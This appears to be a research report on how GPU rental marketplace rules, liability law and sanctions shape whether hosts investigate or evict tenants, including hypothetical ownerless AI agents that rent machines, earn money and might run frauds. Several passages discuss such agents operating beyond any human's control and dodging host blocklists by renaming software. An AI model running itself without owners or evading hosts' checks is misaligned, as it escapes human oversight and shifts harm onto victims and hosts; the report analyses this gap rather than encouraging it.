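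Other marketplaces mostly use scores. On Vast.ai, a machine's reliability score drops if it loses its connection or a tenant's programs fail to start. Restarting a machine during a rental also lowers the score, though less if the host has scheduled maintenance first. Time offline lowers the score less for machines with low average earnings, so interrupting a profitable tenant probably reduces a host's score more than interrupting a less profitable one.

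The score affects whether Vast.ai marks a machine as verified, which makes it easier to rent out. Vast.ai typically favours machines with uptime of at least 99.99%, which allows about 53 minutes offline a year. Its guidance is inconsistent about whether a machine can lose its verified status for a low score alone. The guidance also lists "detected abuse or policy violations" among the common causes of losing that status, but doesn't explain whether this includes abuse by a tenant. If it does, a Vast.ai host has a direct reason to care what its tenants do.

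Clore.ai, another marketplace, ranks hosts mainly by uptime, according to its *Server Rating System*. Rentals completed without problems also improve the rating, and a host presumably loses that credit if it evicts a tenant. As of May 2025, Runpod lowered a host's score for any event outside scheduled maintenance that might affect customers, even on machines the host no longer listed. By August 2026 it described its supply as its own fleet, so the rule may have lapsed.

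Some networks go further and confiscate deposits, a penalty known as slashing. Aethir, a GPU network with its own token, checks every minute that each machine is online. Its *Slashing Mechanism*, on its website in September 2025, sets penalties that rise as monthly uptime falls. At 95% to 99% uptime, the host owes 10% of its service fee. Below 70%, it owes the whole fee plus its entire deposit, and Aethir ends the order. A host that kept the example's machine offline for the last 10 days of a 30-day order would have 67% uptime and lose $5,760 plus its deposit.

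Aethir uses the money to compensate tenants for interrupted service. It also takes a host's full original deposit if a machine performs worse than advertised. These rules don't penalise a host for serving a harmful tenant. They don't cover a host that removes one tenant while keeping its machine online, so the penalty for that is unclear.

The GPU network io.net also requires deposits, such as 16,000 of its IO tokens for a machine with eight H100s. It can slash them for "spoofing" (faking hardware), compromising data or providing poor service. Hosts have a month to appeal, and io.net then destroys the tokens instead of giving them to tenants. Both networks slash deposits for faults in the host's own conduct or equipment. Compromising data is the only offence on either list that a host might commit while investigating a tenant.

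### Rules against looking

TensorDock's hosts need its written consent to access a customer's data or any service the customer is using, even if the customer agrees. A host that breaches confidentiality must cover the losses, and TensorDock can seize past earnings for a serious or repeated breach of the agreement. A host that investigates a tenant without this consent therefore risks losing money, in addition to spending a technician's time.

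This ban makes it harder for a host to meet the requirement for documented evidence of illegal activity. A host that suspects a crime can't open the customer's files to confirm it unless TensorDock agrees first, so it would need other evidence, such as an abuse report, a police request or the traffic leaving its network.

TensorDock's use policy forbids spam, fake accounts, automated bulk activity and unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. An agent that sold its services through fake human profiles would break these rules, but one that openly sold translations probably wouldn't, even if no one owned it.

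Vast.ai requires hosts to isolate and protect tenants' data. In *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, it assures customers that hosts have "limited incentive to access client data" because trust and verified status take time to build, misusing data could ruin a host's reputation, and finding valuable data is expensive. Vast.ai is describing theft, but a host trying to find out whether a tenant was dangerous would face the same risk to its status and the same search expense.

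A host's reputation on the marketplace is tied mostly to its machine. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of GPU clouds by a chip research firm, criticizes Vast.ai for showing renters little about a host beyond its country. A host that few tenants could name has little reason to worry that a bad tenant would hurt its brand.

Investigating is much easier on Akash, where a host can print each tenant's manifest. According to Akash Network, the manifest includes any credentials needed to download private software, as well as environment variables, which are settings passed to a program when it starts. Programmers often keep passwords and access keys in these variables, so a host that checked every manifest for ownerless agents would see the secrets of many honest tenants.

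### Tenants that hosts wanted to remove

Akash hosts have asked for ways to refuse tenants since at least 2022, so at least some of them care what tenants run. Akash Network's *Content Moderation Working Group* met five times between 22 December 2022 and 28 February 2023. It aimed to give hosts control over the applications on their machines, and its first goal was to agree on which problem to solve.

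In March 2023 the developers of Praetor, a tool for managing Akash hosts, requested about $50,000 from the network's community fund. In Akash Network's *Praetor (Provider Client) Funding*, they promised to build features within five months that would let hosts refuse particular wallets and ban leases that used particular software. They complained of "inappropriate or harmful material" on hosts' platforms, which they thought made users feel unsafe.

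In *Provider Content Moderation*, Murty (2024) proposed a community database of offensive applications, organised by region, that hosts could adapt to their own policies. He argued that hosts need to protect their brand "from being tarnished". The proposal, AEP-38, was still a draft in July 2025, with a target date of 31 December 2026. AEP-82, which dealt with a notice period, went from creation to final version in 50 days. A notice period is easier to agree on than a list of offensive software, but the difference in speed also suggests that Akash put tenants' security ahead of hosts' control.

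Akash hosts could use a script that searches the manifests on their machines every five minutes for the names of blocked software images (packaged programs) and closes the matching leases. Akash added the script to its official documentation in April 2023, and Akash Network's *Operations* still listed blocking images among a host's day-to-day tasks in August 2026.

The script names two images as examples, `packetstream/psclient` and `traffmonetizer/cli`, both switched off until a host enables them. PacketStream and Traffmonetizer pay people to share their internet connection so that strangers can route traffic through it. The script doesn't explain why a host might block them, but the likely reasons are that a tenant could rent a tiny amount of computing and earn money from the host's bandwidth, and that any complaints about the strangers' traffic would go to the host.

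These tenants may well have paid their rent on time. Hosts probably wanted them out because they cost more than they paid, as the economic model predicts. Such evictions aren't evidence that hosts would remove a tenant that cost them nothing. The script also doesn't show how many hosts used it or how many leases it closed.

Blocking images would do little against an ownerless agent, because a tenant can avoid the script by publishing the same program under a new name. A host that blocked common AI software would also evict its honest tenants. Hosts now have to do more work to automate evictions. In late 2026, Akash Network warned against running the old command-line tool inside the host's software, as the script does. It tells hosts to use a separate signing key with limited powers, exact rules, an audit trail and alerts.

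Akash Network's *Reserved Instances* describes a simpler option for hosts, a whitelist that limits their bids to wallets they have approved. A host that uses one never leases to a stranger, so it avoids the cost of evicting one later. But the whitelist covers all of a host's machines, and each tenant has to contact the host directly to be added. With more than half of Akash's GPUs idle in 2026, few hosts could afford to turn strangers away.

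Evicting a tenant can also make an Akash host look unreliable. Tenants often blamed hosts for closed leases when the cause was a lack of funds or a fault in the tenant's own software. Akash Network therefore decided in *Lease Termination Reasons* (2024) to show tenants why each lease closed, and completed the work in June 2026. None of the four reason codes mentions abuse, so a tenant evicted for it would see a vague or false reason. This matters little for now because Akash has no reputation score for hosts. Its developers have discussed one but held back, partly for fear of penalising some hosts unfairly.

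### The worked example under these terms

The table applies the rules to the example's four-GPU machine, with the chance of a harmful tenant still at 0.5% and the expected loss from keeping one at $100,000. The second row assumes that the harm builds up evenly over a 90-day stay, so a third of it happens during a 30-day notice period. The last row assumes three days offline, the maximum charge for lost data, and five empty days.

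| How the host ends the lease | D | Value of a look, strict liability | Loss from a look (besides c), knowledge-based liability | Risk of harm above which eviction pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash, no notice period | $960 | $495 | $4.80 | 0.96% |
| Akash or TensorDock, 30 days' notice | $960 | $329 | $171 | 1.4% |
| TensorDock, documented illegality | $3,648 | $482 | $18 | 3.6% |
| TensorDock, machine switched off | $10,176 | $449 | $51 | 10.2% |

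Notice periods have the largest effect on whether a host investigates a tenant. They cost the host no extra rent, but they require it to keep serving a tenant for another month after learning that the tenant is harmful. Under knowledge-based liability, this raises the expected cost of investigating from $4.80 to $171 per tenant. If a court wouldn't hold the host liable for harm it had promised not to interrupt, the cost would stay at $4.80.

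The fines matter more to a host deciding whether to evict. With $100,000 at stake in court, the expected loss is large enough that a host would remove a tenant it knew to be harmful, even at the highest fine in the table. But a host with few assets has much less to lose in court. If the chance of losing a lawsuit is 10%, using TensorDock's illegality exit makes financial sense only if a court could collect at least $36,480 from the host. Without the free fortnight, that threshold would be $9,600.

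The rules of Vast.ai, TensorDock and Aethir therefore penalise eviction more than keeping a bad tenant, because they set specific penalties for interruptions and almost none for serving someone harmful. Akash is close to neutral. A host that hasn't agreed to a notice period can evict anyone and lose only the income from the days its hardware sits empty, but Akash doesn't reward it for doing so.

This imbalance isn't necessarily a mistake, because the same rules stop hosts from throwing out honest tenants when rents rise. In the worked example, a 30-day notice period would have reduced the host's potential gain from replacing its tenant after the May 2026 rent rise by about $2,190. Vast.ai's fixed end dates protect tenants in the same way. If a marketplace let hosts evict tenants on suspicion alone, it would have trouble telling whether a host was really suspicious or just wanted a higher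 rent.

Marketplaces differ greatly in how quickly a host can remove a well-behaved agent that has no owner. An Akash host can evict it immediately, a Vast.ai host can let its rental expire, and a TensorDock host can give a month's notice. TensorDock's faster exit requires evidence of illegal activity, and having no owner isn't such evidence. If the agent later turns out to be harmful, the host can't expect much help from the marketplace. TensorDock accepts no liability for customers' misuse of a host's machines, including damage from malicious software.

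## Law: what a host risks by keeping a tenant

The worked example's expected loss of $100,000 from keeping a harmful tenant is probably far too high for most hosts. Most of the laws that could apply to a GPU host do so only once it knows of a specific wrong. The main exception is US sanctions law, under which the Treasury can fine a host that knew nothing. A US export rule of November 2026 treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it applies only to very large operators.

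### Knowledge under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024 to services that store information for customers in the EU, including cloud computing. Article 6 exempts a hosting service from liability for what its customers store, provided that it doesn't know of illegal activity or content. For damages claims, a host also loses the exemption if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A host that learns of something illegal stays exempt only if it quickly removes the material or blocks access to it. A court is unlikely to accept an Akash notice period as an excuse for delay, since the host can still delete the tenant's programs before the period ends.

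Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to search for signs of illegality, so a host doesn't have to read its tenants' manifests. Under Article 7, hosts that voluntarily investigate in good faith don't lose their exemption from liability just for doing so. But they must act on whatever they find, so rules that base liability on knowledge still discourage them from looking.

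Article 16 requires every hosting service to give outsiders an easy electronic way to report illegal content. The person reporting has to explain why the content is illegal and where it is. A report counts as knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination.

The DSA spares firms with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of up to €10 million from many duties, such as publishing yearly transparency reports. Articles 6, 8 and 16 have no such exception, so someone who rents out four GPUs as a business would in principle need a reporting channel, although few home hosts probably have one. The maximum fine is 6% of yearly turnover. For a host with no other business who earned the early 2026 Akash average of about $1,450 a month in rent, that is roughly $1,040. The DSA also leaves it unclear whether the host, the marketplace or both provide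 the service.

### Knowing isn't enough: *Taamneh* and *Cox*

American courts require more than knowledge of a customer's wrongdoing to hold a provider liable. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a statute that makes people liable for knowingly giving substantial assistance to an act of terrorism. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies knew that Islamic State supporters used their services, but the Court required conscious and culpable participation in the attack. It held that offering them the same service as everyone else did not meet that standard, and it found no general duty to cut off customers found to be using a service for illicit ends.

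A GPU host also offers every tenant much the same service, but it can be more closely connected to the harm. The relatives couldn't tie the nightclub attack to any particular use of Twitter, whereas an agent might run an entire fraud on one host's machine. The Court left room for liability where a provider's help is unusually direct or extensive.

*Cox v. Sony* (2026) is closer to the case of a host with a profitable bad tenant. Cox, an internet provider, received at least 163,148 notices of copyright infringement over two years and terminated 32 subscribers for infringement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Sony and other music companies argued that Cox kept repeat infringers for their subscription fees while cutting off customers who didn't pay, according to Harness IP's *The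 Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). A jury awarded the companies $1 billion.

The Supreme Court reversed in *Cox v. Sony* on 25 March 2026. Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices, while Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed only with the result (Crouch, *Knowledge Isn't Enough*, 2026). The majority held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe. A plaintiff can show this intent only by proving that the provider actively encouraged infringement or supplied a service tailored to it, according to Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music*. Cox had done neither, since internet access has substantial lawful uses. Sotomayor would have kept an older test based on material contribution and left other forms of secondary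 liability open, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision* (2026).

GPU rental also has substantial lawful uses, so a US host that learns its tenant is copying films can probably keep the tenant and the rent without committing contributory infringement. Vicarious liability requires a direct financial interest in the infringement. The appeals court had already rejected that claim against Cox because subscribers paid the same fee whether or not they infringed, and a host's fixed rent seems similar. In the EU, notice of the copying could end the host's exemption from liability, so the host may have to evict a tenant it could probably keep in the US.

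*Cox* concerns only copyright. In other areas of US law where liability does depend on knowledge, a host can't always protect itself by refusing to find out. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A host that never reads manifests doesn't meet this test because it has no particular suspicion, but one that deletes a credible abuse report unread comes much closer to meeting it.

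### The CyberBunker trial

CyberBunker was a bulletproof host, one that promises customers it will ignore complaints, and it operated from a former NATO bunker in Traben-Trarbach in western Germany. The appeal judgment by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, BGH (2023), describes the business in detail. Its founder had run a similar data centre in the Netherlands, where firefighters found an ecstasy laboratory while putting out a fire. He moved to the German site in 2013 and stayed in business until police raided it on 26 September 2019.

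CyberBunker's customers ordered by email and gave no name. Over 90% of rent payments were in Bitcoin, and customers who paid anonymously got a discount. CyberBunker told customers on its website that it didn't know who they were and wasn't interested. It would host anything except child pornography and terrorism, and it promised paying customers a "stay online policy, no matter what!"

An honest token-paid marketplace may also know its tenants only by their wallets, but CyberBunker differed in how it treated complaints. Staff left about 80% of abuse reports unread and usually ignored the rest. When they replied, they used false names and wrote that the abuse would stop, while telling the customer they would try to keep the server online. They also offered customers new internet addresses and a paid "stealth service" to hide them. The few times staff switched a server off after repeated complaints,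 they did so because their own internet supplier might otherwise have blocked CyberBunker.

In December 2021, the regional court in Trier convicted all eight defendants of membership of a criminal organisation. The founder received five years and nine months in prison, and a former intern received a one-year suspended sentence. The bookkeeper received three years, although the court couldn't establish that she had known of any specific crime.

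The same court acquitted the defendants of aiding the crimes committed on their servers. These included 243,786 offences on three trading sites, almost all of them drug deals. The Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittals in September 2023 after prosecutors appealed. The outcome depended on when the founder knew about the crimes.

| Customer | Offences the court found | Last offence | When the founder learned of it | What he did |
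|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabis Road, a drug market | 3,955 | 24 August 2014 | 26 August 2014, from emails with the customer | Kept hosting it |
| Wall Street Market, mainly drugs | 239,617 | 2 May 2019 | After the authorities seized a server on 2 May 2019 | Too late to matter |
| Fraudsters, a forum selling drugs, forged money and false papers | 214 | No later than 10 March 2017 | No proof that he ever did | Nothing |
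| Two online drug shops | 46 | 23 October 2017 | Perhaps only on 30 October 2017, from a police inquiry | Kept hosting them |
| A botnet (a network of hijacked computers) | An alleged attempt at sabotage | Before the report | 13 December 2016, from an abuse report | Shut the servers down at once |

Under German law, a person is guilty of aiding a crime only if they know its essential features, in particular what kind of wrong it is, or at least think that kind of crime possible and accept it. CyberBunker's staff assumed that customers were committing crimes of some sort and didn't mind. The court held that this assumption was too vague to make them guilty of aiding those crimes, and that learning the details afterwards couldn't make their earlier help criminal. It also refused to lower the standard for online crime, saying that any such change was up to parliament.

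The defendants were guilty of membership because their policy was to keep hosting customers even after learning of specific crimes. Continuing to host at that point is aiding, and the court found that it was an essential part of the business. A member didn't need to have personally aided a crime. Knowing the policy, which was on the website, was enough to make the bookkeeper guilty.

A single GPU host is unlikely to face a criminal organisation charge, which requires more than two people and a common purpose beyond each member's wish for money. CyberBunker's operators shared the ideological purpose of offering internet access beyond the reach of the state. Hosts who use the same marketplace to earn their own rent don't share such a purpose.

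The court also considered the older German version of the hosting exemption, which came from the same EU rule as Article 6. It normally protects a host's staff from criminal liability unless they actually know about the content or the crime. CyberBunker couldn't use it, because the exemption covers only neutral, passive technical services, and hiding customers from the police was part of what CyberBunker sold. German courts also protect ordinary professional services, treating them as aiding a crime only if the supplier knows that the customer's conduct is aimed solely at crime, or sees so high a risk of crime that it effectively makes the customer's cause its own.

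The case shows how hard it is to prove that a host knew about its customers' crimes when it avoided finding out. Prosecutors had the seized servers and a full confession from the second-in-command. The defendants could have opened customers' files, but the court found no proof that anyone ever had, and this lack of knowledge protected them from the larger set of charges. In October 2021, before the verdict, a new German offence of running a criminal trading platform came into force, partly because operators could escape the law on aiding by not knowing which goods were for sale. The offence applies to market operators and wouldn't cover an ordinary host.

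The Trier court ordered the founder to forfeit about €868,000, or 83.86% of the €1.03 million in rent it had traced to him, because it thought that was the share from criminal use. The Federal Court of Justice held that he should have lost all the rent, including what lawful customers paid, because renting to them was also part of running the organisation. He kept the difference because the prosecutors hadn't appealed on that point. The Federal Court also treated all the data centre's equipment as tools of the crime and sent the question of confiscating it back to Trier. A host convicted on this basis can therefore lose every machine it used as well as its rent.

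### Sanctions: liability without knowledge

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of people and firms that Americans may not do business with. It can fine an American host for renting to one of them even if the host didn't know the tenant was listed. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty was $377,700 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was higher. Deliberate violations are crimes that carry up to 20 years in prison. EU sanctions, by contrast, excuse anyone who didn't know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking them.

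OFAC's usual starting point for a penalty is much lower than the maximum. For a transaction worth between $1,000 and $10,000, the starting point is $10,000 if the case isn't egregious and the violator didn't report it. The 30-day lease in the worked example, which brings in $5,760, would fall in this band if OFAC treated it as one transaction. If the host reported itself, the starting point would be half the transaction's value, or $2,880. A host that finds a sanctioned tenant thus has a reason to evict it and report the violation.

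The risk of an OFAC penalty doesn't make an expensive search worthwhile. Suppose that one tenant in 1,000 is on OFAC's sanctions list and OFAC catches one such lease in ten. The expected penalty is then $1 per tenant, and evicting the listed tenants would cost the host $0.96 per tenant in lost rent. A check is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than $0.04 per tenant. An Akash host can run a check at almost no cost, because it can see its tenants' wallet addresses and a simple program could compare them with the addresses OFAC publishes for some sanctioned parties.

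OFAC may pursue a case even when the sums are small. In December 2020, the cryptocurrency company BitGo agreed to pay $98,830 over 183 transactions worth about $9,000 in total. BitGo had recorded customers' internet addresses for security but hadn't used them to identify customers in sanctioned places. A host that keeps similar logs and never checks them could be in the same position.

In 2025 the Treasury also sanctioned hosts themselves. In February the US, Britain and Australia listed Zservers, a Russian bulletproof host that had served the LockBit ransomware group. In July the US listed Aeza Group, whose customers included sellers of password-stealing software and a Russian online drug market. In November the three countries listed Media Land, another Russian host used by ransomware groups. That month the US and Britain acted against Hypercore, a British company that Aeza had used to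 evade the July sanctions.

The Treasury can sanction a host without a trial or proof of which customer committed which crime and when. Sanctions can therefore reach businesses like CyberBunker even where a prosecution for aiding would fail. They threaten a general-purpose GPU host much less, because the authorities accused all three firms of deliberately catering to criminals. An ordinary host is more likely to run into sanctions by renting machines to a sanctioned firm that uses a front company.

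It is unclear whether OFAC can sanction an agent that nobody owns. In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that OFAC couldn't sanction the unchangeable programs behind Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the source of cryptocurrency. The court held that the statute covers only property, and that programs nobody could own or control weren't property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. An agent on a rented machine is probably different, since the host can switch it off and its wallet may well belong to somebody. The clearest risk is an agent whose wallet is already on OFAC's sanctions list because of the person who launched it. The address stays on the list until OFAC removes it, whoever now controls the wallet.

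### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Since 19 November 2026, they have also restricted the use of such chips abroad to serve Chinese companies remotely. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (US Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing to a covered company. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

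The rule also requires a data centre's owner or operator to obtain a licence if the centre starts serving such companies after it receives the chips. Centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to comply if they wish to continue. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the requirement applies even to someone who wasn't a party to the original export, so a host abroad that buys second-hand chips isn't automatically exempt.

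Almost every marketplace host falls below the threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 rates about 15,800, so a host would need to provide roughly 760 of them to the companies concerned to reach the threshold. The host in the worked example has four GPUs and would reach about 0.5% of the threshold even if all four were H100s.

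Separate sites count together if their operators link them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Independent hosts that list machines on the same marketplace don't seem to fit that description. If they did, Akash would still fall short, because the 249 GPUs it had in June 2026 would rate under 4 million even if they were all H100s. Vast.ai is larger, so its operators would have more reason to study the definition.

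This rule gives the big operators it binds a real incentive to investigate. The agency requires them to do robust due diligence on customers, including their direct and indirect ownership. Export regulations also count awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, and let officials infer that awareness from wilful avoidance of the facts. A large data centre can't satisfy the rule by not asking. It would have trouble with an ownerless agent, which has no headquarters or parent company, because it would have to show that nobody in China was behind the wallet.

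The rule may affect small hosts when they buy hardware. Advanced chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has a US headquarters or parent company.

### What the law makes of an orderly ownerless agent

No law in the EU or the US appears to make it an offence for a program to run without an owner. The EU's AI Act comes closest, requiring whoever deploys certain high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to assign a person to oversee them. An ownerless agent screening applicants would lack that overseer. But the duty falls on the deployer, and renting out a machine doesn't make a host the deployer of everything on it.

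An agent with nobody in charge usually still has a legal owner. If the owner dies, the wallet and software pass to the heirs, or to the state if there are none. Someone who loses the keys to a wallet still owns its contents. When an online collective dissolves, its former members may have joint claims. An agent could also operate through a company, but the model law that many US states follow for limited liability companies requires a company to dissolve after 90 days without members. A host that finds such an agent is therefore more likely to have found lost property than a program that belongs to nobody.

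If the agent does break the law, the host's criminal liability is uncertain. German law punishes helping another person to commit an intentional crime, and US federal law requires that someone committed the offence before anyone can be convicted of aiding it. An AI agent isn't a legal person, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. If no human intended the crime, a charge of aiding might therefore fail. A host that knew about the crime and kept the machine running could still be at risk, because a prosecutor could argue that the host, as the only person able to stop the agent, committed the crime itself. No court appears to have ruled on this.

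The same gap could also leave the host without a defence. The exemption in Article 6 of the DSA covers information provided by a "recipient of the service", which the DSA defines as a natural or legal person. On a literal reading, a host storing an ownerless agent's output has no such recipient and so no exemption. A court would more likely treat the person who launched the agent, or that person's heirs, as the recipient. Until one does, a cautious European host has a reason to prefer tenants it can identify, but a weak one, because it would need the exemption only if it had done something wrong.

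Strict liability for harmful AI mostly falls on parties other than the host. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defects, without proof of fault. A host that only rents out the hardware isn't a manufacturer, though it might become one if it substantially altered the agent.

Even a victim who wants to complain about an ownerless agent might not reach the right person. Someone who receives a fraudulent message can look up the internet address it came from, but a home host's address is usually registered to its internet provider. Police who looked up a CyberBunker address found the name of a Dutch shell company. An ownerless agent's victims could likewise end up writing to a company that has never heard of the tenant.

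### Rent that comes from crime

A host that accepts rent paid from an agent's criminal earnings could be breaking money-laundering law. To be convicted under the main US statute, the host must know that the money comes from some kind of felony, but needn't know which. That requirement is less strict than the German rule on aiding that defeated the CyberBunker prosecutors. A second US offence covers knowingly handling more than $10,000 of criminal proceeds in a transaction through a financial institution. A month's rent in the worked example is below that amount, and Akash pays it in tiny instalments.

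German law goes further. Since 2021 it has covered the proceeds of any crime, and people who are grossly careless in failing to recognise them face up to two years in prison. A host that charges the market price to a tenant with nothing odd about it is hardly grossly careless, but one that accepts three times the going rate on condition that it asks no questions could be. In Britain, someone who received criminal money in return for something of adequate value has a defence, unless they knew or suspected that the services they supplied might help another person commit a crime.

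These laws apply only if the rent comes from crime, which raises the earlier problem of whether an agent without a human behind it can commit one. They also give a host no reason to trace the income of a tenant that looks honest. A host that followed the tenant's wallet on a public blockchain might become suspicious, and in Britain it could then lose its defence.

### Liability for wrongful eviction

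A host that evicts an ownerless agent risks a lawsuit as well as marketplace penalties. The agent can't sue, but an heir or former member of the collective might claim that the host broke the lease. Damages would normally be small. The blogging agent would have had at most $42 a week left after renting an RTX 4090, so a full year of lost profit comes to under $2,200, and few people would hire a lawyer for that. An agent's clients could complain that it never finished their work, but their contracts weren't with the host.

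In the EU, Article 17 of the DSA requires a host to give a customer reasons when it ends a service because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. The duty applies only if the host has the customer's electronic contact details, which an Akash host usually lacks. Article 14 requires hosts to state their restrictions in their terms and enforce them objectively and proportionately, so a host that wanted to evict ownerless agents would have a stronger legal position if its terms already required every tenant to have a responsible person. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives hosts some protection for good-faith decisions to restrict material they consider objectionable. It is unclear whether this covers evicting a tenant whose material is acceptable but who has no owner.

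The largest claim against a host could come from deleting the tenant's data. An agent may keep the only copy of its wallet's keys on the rented machine, and closing the lease can destroy them. If the wallet held $50,000, the heirs would lose it permanently, which would give them a much better reason to sue than a broken lease. The host could save the money by copying the keys first, but it would then be able to spend somebody else's money, and on TensorDock it would need the marketplace's written consent even to look at the tenant's data.

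## Studies of how web hosts treat harmful customers

Under knowledge-based liability, a host has to act once it learns of a wrong, usually from a complaint. Web hosting companies have been handling such complaints since the 1990s. Researchers have timed how long harmful websites stay up, submitted their own abuse reports, interviewed providers, and examined the seized records of two hosts known for tolerating abuse.

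### Takedown times

Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, compared how long different kinds of harmful website stayed online. They tracked phishing sites, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords, with their own monitoring system. They used daily checks by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, to track child abuse images. They also included fake escrow agents, which take a buyer's money and vanish, and sites that recruit "mules" to pass on stolen money.

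| Type of site | Sites | Mean hours online | Median hours online | Who pressed for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on hacked machines, known to the imitated company | 105 | 3.5 | 0 | The company |
| Phishing on free web space, known to the imitated company | 240 | 4.3 | 0 | The company |
| Phishing on hired networks of hijacked computers | 314 | 96 | 25.5 | Mostly banks |
| Fake escrow agents | 696 | 222 | 24.5 | Volunteers |
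| Mule recruitment | 67 | 308 | 188 | Volunteers, as a low priority |
| Child abuse images | 2,585 | 719 | 288 | Hotlines and police |
| Illegal pharmacies on hired networks of hijacked computers | 82 | 1,371 | 1,405 | Almost nobody |

A median of zero means that most of the sites had gone before the researchers' system could visit them.

Neither technology nor law explains much of the difference in removal times. Illegal pharmacies lasted 14 times as long as phishing sites on the same sort of network. No statute sets out how to demand the removal of a phishing site, and courts almost never got involved, yet hosts removed those sites fastest. Child abuse images are illegal nearly everywhere but stayed up for a month on average. The IWF contacted British hosts directly and expected removal within about two days. For sites abroad, it told the police or a partner hotline in that country instead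 of the host.

Moore and Clayton conclude that the complainant's motivation matters most to how quickly a site is removed. Their best evidence comes from 395 phishing sites on free web space. The 240 that the imitated company knew about lasted 4.3 hours on average, while the other 155, which the researchers heard about from other sources, lasted 115 hours. Those sites were just as criminal, but the hosts didn't remove them quickly without a complaint. The company may have missed the sites that were hardest to find, which would exaggerate the gap, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

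A smaller case supports the same conclusion. In October 2007, mule recruiters used the name of a real firm, Draper Investment, on seven web addresses. All seven went down together after an average of 40 hours, apparently because the firm took action. About a week later the recruiters reused the design under an invented name, Cronos Investment. Those sites lasted 214 hours on average, with no real firm to object to them.

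But most of these hosts lost no rent by complying, because the phishers used free web space or broke into other people's machines. In the break-ins, a takedown often helped the host's real customer. The takedown times show that hosts respond to a persistent complainant when they lose no revenue by doing so, but they are weaker evidence of how hosts would treat a paying tenant.

### What happens to complaints about paying customers

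*Driving in the Cloud* (Nappa, Rafique and Caballero, 2013) followed 488 exploit servers, machines that infect the computers of people who visit a web page, for 11 months from March 2012. Most of the hosting customers in the study were paying. At least 60% of the servers were with cloud hosting companies, mainly on rented virtual machines that the renter fully controlled, much as a GPU tenant controls a leased machine. Half of the servers stopped within 16 hours, but one in ten ran for more than a week.

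From September 2012, the researchers reported servers that had been running for at least a day, attaching a recording of the server attacking a test computer. They sent 19 reports and got seven replies. Servers lasted another 4.3 days on average after being reported, 3.0 days where the provider replied and 5.1 where it didn't.

Results were uneven even among the providers that replied. One disconnected its customer at once. Another forwarded the report to its customer and disconnected them only after a second complaint. A large American provider sent an automatic message saying that it couldn't investigate every report. A Dutch provider insisted that the researchers contact its customer first and wait five days, and the server went offline only after they complained to the provider again.

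Nineteen reports is a tiny sample, and attackers often leave without any pressure, so these survival times can't show how much a complaint helps. Jhaveri, Cetin and colleagues (2017) ended their review of the field, *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime*, by calling for experiments that could establish cause and effect.

*Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) uses a much larger set of records, which Dutch investigators copied when they raided a hosting company in September 2020. The paper doesn't name the company, which police and the press had called bulletproof and which was still trading in 2025. The records cover 1,309,540 abuse reports over nine years. Only 2.6% of the reports led the company to tell the customer that somebody had complained, which was the mildest possible response.

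| Subject of the report | Reports | Share leading to a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Child abuse images and other harmful content | 9,247 | 45.6% |
| Spam | 40,118 | 19.0% |
| Control servers for hijacked computers, and attacks that flood a target with traffic | 9,480 | 11.1% |
| Malware, phishing and password guessing | 146,572 | 8.6% |
| Scanning other networks for weaknesses, and comment spam | 68,546 | 3.9% |
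| Copyright and trademarks | 1,000,730 | 0.4% |

Eviction was even rarer. The company terminated four of the 3,114 customers who drew complaints, all for flooding attacks. It kept one server reseller that drew more than 18,000 reports about malware, phishing and password guessing. In December 2014 the company told another reseller that it wanted to stop hosting cybercrime and had shut down all of the reseller's servers, but after some negotiation the two resumed business as before.

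Bijmans and colleagues are reluctant to generalise from one company with a bad reputation. An ordinary host would presumably pass on more than 2.6% of its reports. The company's records are more useful for comparing the complaints it acted on with those it ignored.

### Why providers act

In 2007, researchers from Delft and Michigan State held 41 interviews with 57 professionals whose organisations had to deal with malware. Van Eeten and Bauer (2008), in *Economics of Malware*, asked what incentives such organisations have to act. Four stand out for internet providers:

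- Support costs. Customers with infected computers phone for help, and each call takes up staff time.
- Blacklisting. Other networks refuse email from addresses on a blacklist, which can cut off innocent customers too.
- Relations with other networks. Providers depend on one another to carry traffic and deal with abuse, and one that never cooperates may lose that help.
- Brand. A provider known for spam and malware may lose customers.

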